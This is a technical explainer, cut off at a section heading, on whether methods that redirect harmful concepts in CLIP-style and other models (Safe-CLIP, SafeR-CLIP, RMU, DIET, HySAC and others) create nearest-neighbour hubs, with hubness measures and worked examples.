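# Does redirecting harmful concepts create hubs in embedding spaces?

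## Nearest neighbours, hubs and how hubness is measured

A hub is a data point that is among the nearest neighbours of far more points than expected. Some safety methods change an AI model so that harmful texts or images land near safe content, and the question is whether this redirection creates hubs or strengthens existing ones. If it does, search and automatic labelling could get worse, and different groups of people could be treated less evenly. It would then matter whether the known corrections for hubs help.

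No published study appears to have counted hubs before and after redirection, so the answer has to be inferred from experiments that measured other things in redirected models and from research on hubs in other settings.

### Embeddings and nearest neighbours

An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that a model assigns to a text or an image. Training places related items close together, so a photograph of a dog should lie nearer to a photograph of a wolf than to one of a teapot. "Close" usually means a high cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

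cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b, written cos(a, b), is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If every vector has length one, the squared distance between a and b equals 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so ranking neighbours from most to least similar gives the same order as ranking them from nearest to farthest.

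Much of the work on redirection concerns CLIP-like models. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder that map their inputs into the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. A batch of N pairs gives N² combinations of an image with a text. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. Each batch held 32,768 true pairs, so every training step also used more than a billion false pairs.

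Images and captions that share an embedding space can still lie far apart in it. Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *TowerBridge*, examined 21 CLIP models on COCO, a standard set of photographs with five captions each. In the median model, the average squared distance between a photograph and its own caption was 1.38, equivalent to a cosine of about 0.31. To be the photograph's nearest neighbour among the captions, a caption only has to be closer to it than the others are.

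A search ranks a set of stored items, called the gallery, by their similarity to a query. For example, a gallery might hold three photographs: a dog on a beach, a child on a beach and a parked car. If the query "a dog running on sand" has similarities of 0.32, 0.27 and 0.15 to them, the search returns them in that order. The top result is the query's nearest neighbour.

Zero-shot classification, which labels images without training on the classes in question, is the same operation with the roles exchanged. The image is the query, and the gallery consists of short texts such as "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a horse". The embedding of each text is the prototype of its class. If an image has similarities of 0.24, 0.29 and 0.21 to the dog, cat and horse prototypes, the model labels it a cat. With this method, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an older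 image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images ResNet-50 was trained on.

### Counting appearances

Both tasks use neighbour lists, so a point that appears in too many of them distorts the results of both. The basic count is the k-occurrence, N_k(x), which *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) defines as the number of other points in a data set that have x among their k nearest neighbours. With n points there are n lists of k places each, so the average N_k is always k, and one point can appear in more lists only if others appear in fewer.

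A hub is a point whose N_k lies far above that average. There is no agreed cut-off, though the Python package scikit-hubness uses N_k greater than 2k, according to its documentation page *Hubness analysis*. An antihub is a point with N_k = 0, though usage varies a little. In one figure, *NeighborRetr*, by Lin, Wang and colleagues, uses the word for any item with fewer than four appearances, which makes antihubs look more common.

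Six points on a flat map can produce both. The example uses each point's two nearest neighbours by straight-line distance (k = 2).

| Point | Position | Its two nearest neighbours | N_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | (0, 0) | B, C | 5 |
| A | (3, 1) | B, H | 2 |
| B | (2, −1) | A, H | 2 |
| C | (−2, −1) | D, H | 2 |
| D | (−3, 0) | C, H | 1 |
| E | (1, 5) | A, H | 0 |

H appears in every list except its own and is a hub even by the 2k rule. E has two nearest neighbours, like every other point, but appears in no list. If these points were stored photographs and the other five served as queries, no search would return E in its first two results. H is among E's neighbours, but E is not among H's. Feldbauer and Flexer (2018) note in *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces* that such one-way relations become more common as hubness grows, because a hub is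 close to very many points but has only k places in its own list. H has a high count because it is in the middle, and hubs usually form in central or crowded regions.

### Four measures and their blind spots

Hubness is the inequality of the counts. The traditional measure is the skewness of N_k, with μ for the mean of the counts and σ for their standard deviation:

S = mean of (N_k − μ)³ / σ³

*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) explains that when neighbour relations are mostly mutual, the counts gather symmetrically around k and the skewness is near 0. A long tail of hubs makes the skewness positive. The six points have a skewness of 0.84. Radovanović and colleagues scattered 10,000 points uniformly at random and, with k = 5, found a skewness of 0.12 in three dimensions and 5.45 in a hundred. Because skewness cubes the deviations, it is very sensitive to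 a few extreme items. Its highest possible value also grows roughly with the square root of the number of items, so it is a poor way to compare a small gallery with a large one.

The share of antihubs is simpler:

A = (number of points with N_k = 0) / n

The antihub share is one in six, or 17%, in the example. It does not measure the hubs themselves or distinguish an item that appears once from one that appears often. It also depends heavily on k, so it is hard to interpret unless k is reported. Radovanović and colleagues cite results for randomly scattered points in which the counts approach a Poisson distribution with mean k, the usual pattern for events that occur independently. Under that distribution, chance alone leaves a share e^(−k) of the points with no appearances, or 37% at k = 1 and 0.7% at k = 5.

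Two further measures come from the study of income. The Gini coefficient averages the gap between every pair of counts and scales it by the mean:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |N_k(i) − N_k(j)| / (2n²μ)

It runs from 0, where all counts are equal, to nearly 1, where a single item has everything. The six points score 0.39. The Robin Hood index is the share of list places that would have to move to make all the counts equal:

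R = Σᵢ |N_k(i) − μ| / (2 Σᵢ N_k(i))

The Robin Hood index here is 0.25, because three of the twelve places would have to move from H, two to E and one to D, to make the counts equal. Lin and colleagues print the formula with an average in the numerator instead of a sum, which would make the index shrink as the data set grows. *Fast approximate hubness reduction for large high-dimensional data*, by Feldbauer, Leodolter and colleagues, introduced the index as an easily interpreted measure of hubness for large data sets. The scikit-hubness documentation describes a value of 0.56 as rather high.

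The Gini coefficient and the Robin Hood index are calculated from the same curve of cumulative shares, and *Modeling the Evolution of Networks as Shrinking Structural Diversity* (2020) reports that they correlated highly when applied to the number of links per node in networks. A k-occurrence is also a number of links, so reporting both indices usually adds little. However, if places move from a mild hub to the worst hub, the Gini coefficient rises while the Robin Hood index does not change, because both items were already above the mean.

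Neither index shows where the inequality lies. Two imaginary classifiers with 1,000 classes can illustrate this. Their counts are numbers of predictions, so k is 1.

| How the predictions fall | Skewness | Antihub share | Gini | Robin Hood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 classes share them equally, 500 get none | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One class gets half, 999 share the rest equally | 31.6 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

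Skewness does not reveal the problem in the first classifier at all, and the antihub share does not reveal it in the second. The second is closer to what one would fear from redirection toward a single point. The choice of k also matters there, because an item can appear only once in each list and so can fill at most 1/k of all places. At k = 10, a single new hub that appeared in every list would shift the Robin Hood index by at most 0.10. A small change in that index is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened, and the count of the most frequent item should be reported with it.

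None of the four measures distinguishes results that fit the query from results that don't. A photograph that fits many queries should have a high count. Alomari and colleagues therefore also count how many wrong top results are hubs.

### One set of points, or queries against a gallery

In the example, every point was both a query and a candidate. In search, the queries and the gallery are separate sets, and only gallery items can become hubs. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) illustrates the problem with two queries and two gallery items, where one gallery item is a hub that lies too close to the query it does not match. The same formulas apply, except that with m queries and n gallery items the average count is mk/n instead of k.

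*MINER* (2026), a method for finding rare objects in photographs, used 8,231 text queries, 3,248 images and k = 10 in its test, so an even spread would give each image about 25 appearances. The most frequent image had 212, the skewness was 2.35, and 1.6% of the images appeared in no list. With an average of 25, practically every image would appear at least once by chance. A correction for hubs cut the share of unseen images to 0.4% but lowered the highest count only to 182, so one measure of hubness can improve much more than another.

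Redirection mostly affects hubness between queries and gallery, because it changes where a harmful query lands relative to the stored items. A method that retrains only the text encoder leaves every image embedding in place, so hubness among the images cannot change even if the search results do. Counting over a pooled set of images and captions does not help either. When Alomari and colleagues did so, the median share of captions among an image's ten nearest neighbours was 0.0%, so a pooled count would cover image-to-image and text-to-text relations but miss the text-to-image relations that search depends on. The counts also depend on the queries used, so a test with ordinary captions would miss a hub that attracts only harmful queries.

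Zero-shot classification is the query-and-gallery case with k = 1, and a class that receives a disproportionate share of the predicted labels is a prediction hub. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from classical hubness and measure it with the Gini coefficient of the predicted-class counts. Across 50 data sets, Feldbauer and Flexer found that nearest-neighbour counts for values of k from 5 to 30 correlated very highly with one another, but less so with the counts for k = 1. Hubness in top-ten lists is therefore an unreliable guide to how concentrated the predictions are.

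### How much hubness is ordinary

Hubs are common in models that nobody has redirected. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) measured hubness in four image encoders on four photo collections, finding each point's five nearest neighbours (k = 5) within the same set of points. It reports the antihub share and how often the most frequent 1% of points appear as neighbours on average, as a multiple of the average for all points. Without hubness, the antihub share would be below 1% and the multiple slightly above 2.

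| Encoder | Numbers per embedding | Top 1% relative to average | Antihubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 9.8 to 16.6 | 20% to 31% |
| Inceptionv3 | 2,048 | 5.7 to 12.9 | 20% to 28% |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 4.4 to 6.5 | 10% to 14% |
| DINOv3 | 4,096 | 8.0 to 10.1 | 20% to 26% |

Even in the mildest case, DINOv2 on ImageNet, one image in ten is not among any other image's nearest neighbours. The problem is worse in DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, so progress in image models has not removed it.

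For CLIP-style search, the closest equivalent comes from Alomari and colleagues, who counted how often each of 5,000 COCO photographs appeared among the nearest neighbours of their 25,000 captions, and vice versa, at k = 10. Across the 21 models, the median skewness was 1.88 for images and 3.32 for captions, and the median Robin Hood index for images was 0.29. Chance explains part of the gap in skewness, because an image appears 50 times on average and a caption only twice. With those averages, chance alone would produce a skewness of about 0.14 for images and 0.71 for captions, well below both medians. CLIP models therefore have hubs before any redirection, so measuring its effect requires counts from both before and after.

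## Where redirection methods send harmful concepts

Whether redirection could create a hub depends first on the target load, which is the number of harmful inputs that share a target. Suppose a safety team redirects 10,000 harmful captions. If each has its own target, the load is one, and the captions end up as spread out as their targets. If they all share a target and training fully succeeds, the 10,000 captions land on a single point and return the same search results when used as queries. The stored items closest to that point then appear in 10,000 neighbour lists. Published methods range from a separate target for each input to one target for all of them, and some specify no target.

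### One target for each input

Several later methods for CLIP build on *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023). It trains on quadruplets of a safe photograph v, its safe caption t, an unsafe image v′ and an unsafe caption t′. No such collection existed, so the researchers built ViSU, which has 165,000 quadruplets. The photographs and safe captions come from COCO. To produce the unsafe captions, they fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on 100 hand-picked examples of safe captions rewritten as unsafe ones, then trained it further to prefer rewrites that stayed close to the original meaning. They used an image generator to make an image for each unsafe caption. The unsafe content falls into 20 categories, including violence, nudity, theft and drug use.

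Safe-CLIP fine-tunes the text encoder T and the image encoder V, using frozen copies of the originals, T₀ and V₀, to compute the targets. The ideal target for an unsafe caption is the original model's embedding of the same caption with the unsafe content removed. Training uses the paired safe caption in place of that cleaned version.

Two of the four losses are contrastive, like CLIP's own training. For two lists of N embeddings, a and b, in which aᵢ belongs with bᵢ, the contrastive loss is

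C(a, b) = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ log( e^(cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)/τ) ) + log( e^(cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(cos(aⱼ, bᵢ)/τ) ) ]

The loss is small when each embedding is much more similar to its partner than to the other N − 1 candidates. The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in similarity count. With "mean" for the average over a batch, the four losses are:

| Loss | Formula | Effect |
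|---|---|---|
| Redirection across text and images | C(T(t′), V₀(v)) + C(V(v′), T₀(t)) | Matches unsafe captions with safe photographs, and unsafe images with safe captions |
| Redirection within text or images | −mean[cos(T(t′), T₀(t)) + cos(V(v′), V₀(v))] | Moves each unsafe item toward its safe counterpart |
| Preservation within text or images | −mean[cos(T(t), T₀(t)) + cos(V(v), V₀(v))] | Keeps safe items where they were |
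| Preservation across text and images | C(T(t), V₀(v)) + C(V(v), T₀(t)) | Keeps safe captions matched with their photographs |

The first loss also discourages crowding. It increases an unsafe caption's similarity to its own photograph and lowers the caption's similarity to the other photographs in the batch. Poppi and colleagues used batches of 128, so the loss pushed each caption away from 127 photographs. If many redirected captions moved toward the same photograph, the loss would rise.

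Each safe caption is therefore the target of only one unsafe caption. COCO has five captions for each photograph, so a photograph could be the target of up to five unsafe captions if the training set includes several of them. The validation and test sets use only one. Even with five per photograph, the unsafe captions would be spread across many targets instead of all being sent to one.

*SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) criticises methods that force unsafe concepts toward "single, predefined safe targets". This means that the data set fixes one target in advance for each unsafe input, not that all unsafe inputs share the same target. The criticism is that the fixed target is often a poor match. In one ViSU example, a caption about a gun on a table next to a child is paired with a caption about a cake on a table next to fruit. In another, a man stealing from a cash register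 is paired with a man on a snowboard.

ShieldCLIP (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Safe-CLIP, keeps the one-to-one rule but applies it to fewer inputs. A model asked for unsafe content does not always produce it. For example, a caption about fraud may lead to a picture of an ordinary office. The researchers built a set of 195,000 quadruplets and labelled the generated caption and the generated image separately. In 47.7% of the generated pairs, at least one of the two was safe, and Safe-CLIP's rule would have redirected it anyway. ShieldCLIP leaves safe generated items at their original embeddings. It moves each unsafe item toward its real safe counterpart with the same cosine loss as Safe-CLIP. If only one item of a generated pair is unsafe, ShieldCLIP also matches it with the safe item in that pair. The labels come from automatic classifiers, which agreed with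 people on 86% of the texts and 81% of the images in a check of 1,000 pairs, so some safe items still move and some unsafe ones stay.

### The nearest safe caption

SafeR-CLIP drops the predefined pairs. For each unsafe caption, it searches the whole data set for the most similar safe caption, using the original text encoder:

j*(i) = argmaxⱼ cos(T₀(t′ᵢ), T₀(tⱼ))

Here t′ᵢ is the i-th unsafe caption, tⱼ is the j-th safe caption, and "argmax" picks the j with the highest similarity. The target is the safe caption picked this way, t̂ᵢ, together with its photograph, v̂ᵢ. In the gun example, the rule changes the target from the cake to a child sitting at a table with some food. The unsafe input then has to move a shorter distance, so the training should disturb the rest of the space less.

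Nothing in this rule stops many unsafe captions from choosing the same safe one. Three imaginary unsafe captions, with invented similarities to three safe captions, show how easily it can happen:

| Unsafe caption | "A child at a table with food" | "A cake on a table" | "A man on a bench" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child at a table with a gun | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| A child at a table with a knife | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
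| A child at a table with broken glass | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

The rule assigns all three unsafe captions to the first safe caption, giving it a load of three and the other two safe captions a load of zero. It would assign any more unsafe captions of the same kind there too, because it matches each one separately and does not limit how often a safe caption can be reused.

With unsafe captions as queries and safe captions as the gallery, the load on a safe caption tⱼ under this rule is its k-occurrence N₁(tⱼ), the number of unsafe captions whose nearest safe caption is tⱼ. ViSU has equally many safe and unsafe captions, so the average load is one, as in Safe-CLIP, but a single safe caption could be assigned every unsafe caption. Safe captions that are already hubs for unsafe queries are assigned the most. Yousaf and colleagues compute the assignments once, before training, so training cannot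 even out the loads. Anyone with the data and the original CLIP model can therefore count the loads without training anything.

The photographs are selected as unevenly as the captions, because v̂ᵢ is the photograph paired with the selected caption. If 500 unsafe captions were matched to one safe caption, training would also draw all 500 toward the same photograph. This matters for search, where the gallery usually consists of photographs.

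SafeR-CLIP also replaces the contrastive redirection loss with a relative one. For the image encoder, it is

L = mean log(1 + e^(cos(V(v′), T₀(t′)) − cos(V(v′), T₀(t̂))))

The loss compares the unsafe image v′ with its own unsafe caption t′ and the safe target caption t̂, and falls as the image moves away from t′ and toward t̂. The loss is 0.74 if the image's similarity is 0.30 to t′ and 0.20 to t̂, and 0.64 if those values are reversed. It keeps falling as the gap widens, so training keeps moving the image toward t̂ even after it is closer to t̂ than to t′. The same loss with images and captions swapped trains the text encoder. A cosine loss like Safe-CLIP's moves each unsafe image toward the chosen safe image and each unsafe caption toward the chosen safe caption. The preservation losses are the same as before.

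SafeR-CLIP's relative loss uses only one negative example for each input, the original unsafe counterpart. Yousaf and colleagues dropped the others because Safe-CLIP's contrastive loss often pushes an unsafe input away from good safe alternatives in the same batch. Their reason is sound, but those negatives also kept redirected inputs apart from photographs that belonged to other inputs. SafeR-CLIP thus removes a safeguard against crowding and also allows inputs to share targets. Of the methods that retrain CLIP on pairs of safe and unsafe content, it is the one with the most reason to be checked for new hubs, even though it moves embeddings the least.

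### One target for many inputs

The clearest shared targets come from research on other kinds of model. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove some of it at each step, with a text prompt as a guide. Concept erasure edits the generator so that a prompt for an unwanted concept produces something else, the anchor. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, summarise the usual loss as

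L = mean over c in E of ‖ε(c) − ε₀(a)‖² + ‖ε(n) − ε₀(n)‖²

E is the set of concepts to erase, and a is the anchor. ε₀(c) is the original model's noise prediction for prompt c, and ε(c) is the edited model's. The first term makes the edited model treat every concept in E like the anchor. The second keeps the output for a neutral prompt n unchanged. Earlier methods typically use one anchor for all concepts, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt. Erasing 100 concepts this way gives the anchor a load of 100, and each concept can cover any number of prompts.

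These methods edit the part of the generator that predicts noise. They leave the text embeddings unchanged and there is no gallery to search, so they cannot create a search hub. They are still relevant because researchers have tested how the choice of anchor affects the rest of the model, which they have hardly done for embedding models.

Bui and colleagues chose 25 concepts in five groups, such as dog breeds and vehicles, and had an image classifier check 500 generated pictures of each. They erased one concept at a time. Redirecting "English springer" to an empty prompt badly damaged the other dog breeds, while most unrelated concepts survived. The exceptions were "oboe" and "bell cote", which the model had drawn recognisably only about 60% of the time before the erasure. They then tried seven anchors for "English springer". A synonym did the least damage but failed to erase the concept.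 Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Apart from the synonym, a close relative, such as another breed of spaniel, preserved the other concepts best.

*SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with ten concepts and five types of anchor. Distant, unrelated anchors suppressed the unwanted concept strongly but caused the most damage, both to nearby concepts and to the model as a whole. Anchors that overlapped with the concept left too much of it in place. The best compromise was a sibling, which is a concept from the same category that doesn't overlap with the unwanted one, such as a different breed of dog.

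In these two experiments, Bui and colleagues erased one concept per run, so every anchor had a load of one. The damage from distant anchors therefore came from the distance, and the experiments do not measure the effect of sharing. Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring it by erasing a large group of celebrities, first with "a person" as the anchor for all of them and then with a separate anchor for each. After erasure with an editing method named SPEED, a face recogniser still identified the erased celebrities in 24.2% of pictures with the common anchor and 12.7% with separate ones. Recognition of the celebrities they wanted to keep hardly differed (89.3% and 88.7%). Erasure was therefore less complete with the common anchor, but the separate anchors were also closer to their concepts, so the comparison does not separate the effect of sharing from that of distance.

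Both papers propose choosing the anchor automatically. Bui and colleagues search for the concept, or blend of concepts, whose output the edit disturbs most, excluding synonyms. Zhang and colleagues have a language model suggest sibling concepts, discard those that share too many associations with the unwanted concept, and keep the one that fits most naturally into ordinary prompts. Either approach usually lowers the load, but two erased concepts can still end up with the same anchor. For example, two dog breeds could easily both be replaced by a third.

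RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, shares its target most completely. It is a method for making language models lose dangerous knowledge, and it changes the vectors that a chosen layer inside the model computes for each token, or piece of text. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives its loss as

L = mean over forget texts of ‖h − cu‖² + α · mean over retain texts of ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is the vector in the model being trained, h₀ is the vector in the original model, u is a random unit vector, c sets how far the target cu is from the origin, and α weights the second term. The first term moves the vectors of texts to be forgotten toward cu, and the second keeps the vectors of other texts close to their original values. RMU draws u once, so every token of every text to be forgotten has the same target.

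Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split the first term into two parts. For m vectors zⱼ of dimension d with mean z̄, they write it as

(1/d) ‖z̄ − cu‖² + (1/(md)) Σⱼ ‖zⱼ − z̄‖²

Minimizing the first part of the loss moves the average to the target, and minimizing the second shrinks the spread around the average. For example, if two points in one dimension are at 2 and 6 and the target is at 10, the loss is (64 + 16)/2 = 40. The average is 6 away from the target, which contributes 36, and the spread contributes the other 4. Moving both points up by 6 would remove the 36 but leave the 4, so RMU's loss reaches zero only if the points also collapse onto the target.

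Changing the target does not always stop texts from sharing it. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Adaptive RMU, which sets the target's length for each text according to the length of its original vector. All texts still share the direction u, so they have a single target as measured by cosine similarity, which ignores length. A second variant, Random Steering Vector, gives the texts different targets by adding random noise to each text's original vector. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) replaces the random direction with a vector of plus and minus ones, weighted by how important each feature is for the texts to be forgotten. The weights shape the target, but all texts still share the same pattern of signs.

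A model can forget information without sending it to a shared point. Shkabrii and colleagues propose a loss that only makes the vectors uninformative about the next token. If a model should forget that one parent was a florist and the other a game developer, full collapse under RMU forces it to give the same answer about both parents' jobs, while their method allows two different wrong answers. RMU changes vectors inside a language model, not a search gallery, so it has no direct bearing on search, but it is the limiting case for an embedding method with one safe target.

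### Several targets

*DIET* (Kunananthaseelan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) spreads the inputs over several targets. It is designed to make CLIP forget a class of images, such as one breed of dog, using 16 examples and no images of the other classes. It changes only the image encoder. The targets are the prototypes of the classes to keep, which the text encoder produces from prompts such as "a photo of a leonberger".

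The losses use hyperbolic space, where distances grow ever faster toward the edge. DIET represents this space as the inside of a ball of radius one whose surface is infinitely far away, and places the prototypes practically on the surface. An ordinary distance to them would be infinite, so DIET uses the Busemann function

δ_p(z) = log( ‖p − z‖² / (1 − ‖z‖²) )

where z is the image and p the prototype. It is 0 at the centre of the ball, −1.1 halfway to the prototype and −2.9 nine-tenths of the way, and it keeps falling without limit. An image halfway to the opposite side scores +1.1. Minimising δ_p therefore drives an image outward in the direction of p.

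DIET assigns each image to a prototype using optimal transport, which distributes goods from several sources to several destinations at the lowest total cost. The cost of sending image i to prototype k is δ_pk(zᵢ). The solution is a table of shares Πᵢₖ, and each image goes to the prototype with its largest share, argmaxₖ Πᵢₖ. A further loss keeps the image away from the other prototypes. A low cost means that the image already lies in the prototype's direction, so the rule tends to choose the closest of the wrong classes, although the paper describes the targets as semantically distant.

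Optimal transport usually requires every destination to receive the same total share, but the final argmax can still send most images to one prototype because it assigns each image entirely to the prototype with the largest share. For example, suppose nine images have shares of 55% for prototype A and 45% for prototype B, and a tenth has 5% for A and 95% for B. Both prototypes receive a total of 500%, so the plan is balanced, yet nine of the ten images go to A. All ten could not go to A, because A would then have the larger total.

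Training involves few images. Oxford Pets has 37 breeds, so forgetting one leaves 36 prototypes for 16 images. In use, however, every image of the forgotten breed must be assigned a label, and the redirection targets are the same labels used in zero-shot classification. A prototype that receives many of these images would therefore become a prediction hub directly, without any change to search. The choice of direction also affects the classes to keep, whose accuracy fell on all four data sets in the paper's test without optimal transport.

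### Separation without a substitute

HySAC keeps unsafe content recognisable and puts it in a different region. Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues, in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, also use hyperbolic space, with a centre point, the root, from which everything else branches out. Safe captions should lie closest to the root, followed by safe images, unsafe captions and unsafe images. Training uses ViSU and has two parts. A contrastive part matches captions with images in all four combinations of safe and unsafe, so it still draws an unsafe caption toward its own safe photograph. The other part imposes the order through cones. Each item q has a cone that opens away from the root, with a half-angle of

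ω(q) = arcsin( 2K / (√κ ‖q‖) )

where ‖q‖ is the length of the item's spatial coordinates, κ sets the curvature of the space and K is 0.1. The entailment loss for an item p that belongs inside the cone of q is max(0, φ(p, q) − ηω(q)). The angle φ measures how far p lies off the axis of the cone, and η adjusts the cone's width. The loss is zero inside the cone and grows outside it. A safe caption's cone should contain its photograph, the photograph's cone should contain the unsafe caption, and the unsafe caption's cone should contain the unsafe image.

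Redirection happens only when someone searches. To get safe results, the system moves the query along the straight line to the root until it reaches the typical distance of safe content:

q* = r + τ_X (q − r) / ‖q − r‖

Here r is the root and τ_X is the distance set for the wanted type of content X, such as safe images. Each query keeps its own direction, so different unsafe queries do not all move to a single point. They end up at the same distance from the root, closer to the centre than before. Hubs usually form in central regions, so they can still form without a shared target. Cones are also wider near the centre, so central items have room for many more others in their cones. With κ = 1, a cone has a half-angle of 30 degrees at a length of 0.4 and 6 degrees at a length of 2.

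Alignment Calibration has no substitute target either. Wang and colleagues developed it to break the link between the images and captions of an unwanted concept, and Pujol Vidal, Nasrollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, restate its losses. For N image embeddings xᵢ and their captions tᵢ from the forget set, the two that do the breaking are

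L_pos = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(xᵢ, tᵢ)/τ

L_neg = −(1/(2N²)) Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} [cos(xᵢ, tⱼ) + cos(xⱼ, tᵢ)]/τ

The first loss separates each image from its own caption, and the second moves it toward the captions of other images. Another loss lowers the similarity between the forget items and all captions and images in the batch. Ordinary contrastive training on other pairs preserves the rest of the model.

The second loss implicitly gives the images a shared target. If all vectors have length one, the sum of an image's similarities to the other captions equals its dot product with the sum of those caption vectors. Minimising L_neg therefore draws the image toward the captions' average direction. Pujol Vidal and colleagues used 160 forget pairs per batch, so each image has 159 other captions, and any two images share 158 of them. All 160 images are therefore drawn toward nearly the same place, for instance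 the middle of the captions about dogs. The loss that lowers similarity to everything in the batch works against this, so whether the images gather there depends on how the losses are weighted and needs to be measured.

The hyperbolic version by Pujol Vidal and colleagues also has an optional term that shortens the forget embeddings, which pulls them toward an explicit shared target, the origin at the centre of the space.

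The table describes the methods as their loss functions define them. The loads it lists are only possible ones, because a trained model may not reach its targets.

| Method | Target rule | Possible target load | What is held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | The paired safe caption and photograph | One per caption, up to five per photograph | Safe items stay near their original embeddings |
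| ShieldCLIP | The same, only for items labelled unsafe | One | The same, including safe generated items |
| SafeR-CLIP | The most similar safe caption and its photograph | From none to all unsafe captions, one on average | Safe items stay near their original embeddings |
| Concept erasure, common anchor | One generic or empty prompt | All erased concepts | Text encoder and the output for a neutral prompt |
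| RMU | One random vector | All tokens of the forget texts | Vectors of the retain texts stay near the originals |
| DIET | One of several prototypes of other classes | Several images, with no guarantee of equal loads | Text encoder and class prototypes |
| HySAC | None; queries move toward the root | No shared point, but a shared distance from the root | The gallery and the direction of each query |
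| Alignment Calibration | None stated; in effect the middle of the forget captions | Potentially the whole forget set | No embedding directly; training continues on retained pairs |

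## Why hubs form, and what a shared target should add

Redirected inputs can create a hub only if many of them end up with the same few neighbours. Research on ordinary data has found that hubs form near the centre of a data set or of a group within it. Inputs that gather at a shared target form a group with its own centre.

### Distances that become alike

In many dimensions, the distances between random points become nearly equal. A squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension, and the more terms there are, the more their random differences cancel out. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, gives the standard deviation of the distances, relative to their mean, as approximately

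(σ / 2μ) · (1 / √m)

Here m is the number of dimensions, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the squared difference in one dimension. For normally distributed coordinates with a variance of one, this comes to 0.71/√m, or 41% of the mean distance in three dimensions and 4% in 300. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* illustrates this with 10,000 distances in 300 dimensions, most of them around 25 and none below 20. Cosine similarities also bunch together. Between independent random vectors centred on zero, they vary around 0 by roughly 1/√m, which is 0.036 for a 768-dimensional embedding.

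When distances differ so little, a slight advantage can put a point in many neighbour lists. Lopez Fune simulated 500 points from each of several distributions, in 2 to 10,000 dimensions, and found that hubness rose with the dimension. But concentration alone does not create hubs, because some points also need an advantage that others lack. Salvy and colleagues found no hubs among 20,000 points scattered uniformly over a sphere in 32 dimensions, but many among normally distributed points in the same number of dimensions.

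### Closeness to the mean

That advantage is a central position. For a data set with mean c, the average squared distance from a point x to the points xⱼ in the set is

meanⱼ ‖x − xⱼ‖² = ‖x − c‖² + V

where V is the average squared distance of the points from c. V is the same for every x, so a point closer to the mean is closer, on average, to everything.

Points near the mean are closer to the others on average in any number of dimensions, but this matters more in high dimensions. Normally distributed points in 100 dimensions lie about 10 from the mean, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The average squared distance to the others is 200 for a typical point and 174 for one that lies 8.6 from the mean. In two dimensions, the same advantage would have little effect, because most points have some neighbour right beside them. Hardly any points in 100 dimensions have a neighbour that close,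 so the central point appears in many nearest-neighbour lists.

A central point is closer on average to the other points than a less central one is. Radovanović and colleagues proved that for normal data this gap grows with the dimension, if each point's distance from the mean stays a fixed number of standard deviations from the typical distance. In their simulation of 10,000 normally distributed points, the rank correlation between a point's N₅ and its distance from the mean was −0.05 in three dimensions and −0.88 in twenty. The skewness of N₅ rose from 0.12 in three dimensions to 2.06 in twenty and 19.2 in a hundred.

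Search compares queries with a separate gallery, and a derivation by Suzuki, Hara and colleagues (2013), in *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs*, adapts easily to that. Let h and l be two gallery items and x a random query from a distribution with mean μ. Then

E[h · x − l · x] = (h − l) · μ

If h is more similar than l to the average query, it is also more similar, on average, to individual queries. A few extreme queries could produce that average, so h may still rank below l for most queries. If the queries are normally distributed, h ranks above l for most of them, because the difference in similarity has the same mean and median. Suzuki and colleagues drew queries and stored items from one distribution, but this step uses only the mean of the queries. In text-to-image search, the hubs should therefore be the photographs most similar to the average text query, which may not be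 those closest to the average photograph.

Hubness also depends on how spread out the gallery is. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) cites a result by Shigeto and colleagues that, for a given distribution of queries, a gallery with less variance favours central items less. Suppose queries and gallery are both normal, with the same mean and many dimensions. If one gallery item is two standard deviations more central than another, it is closer to about 84% of the queries when the gallery is as spread out as the queries, but to only 69% when the gallery has half their spread. Shrinking the whole gallery evenly would therefore reduce hubness, but redirection shrinks only the harmful part.

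### Closeness to a local mean

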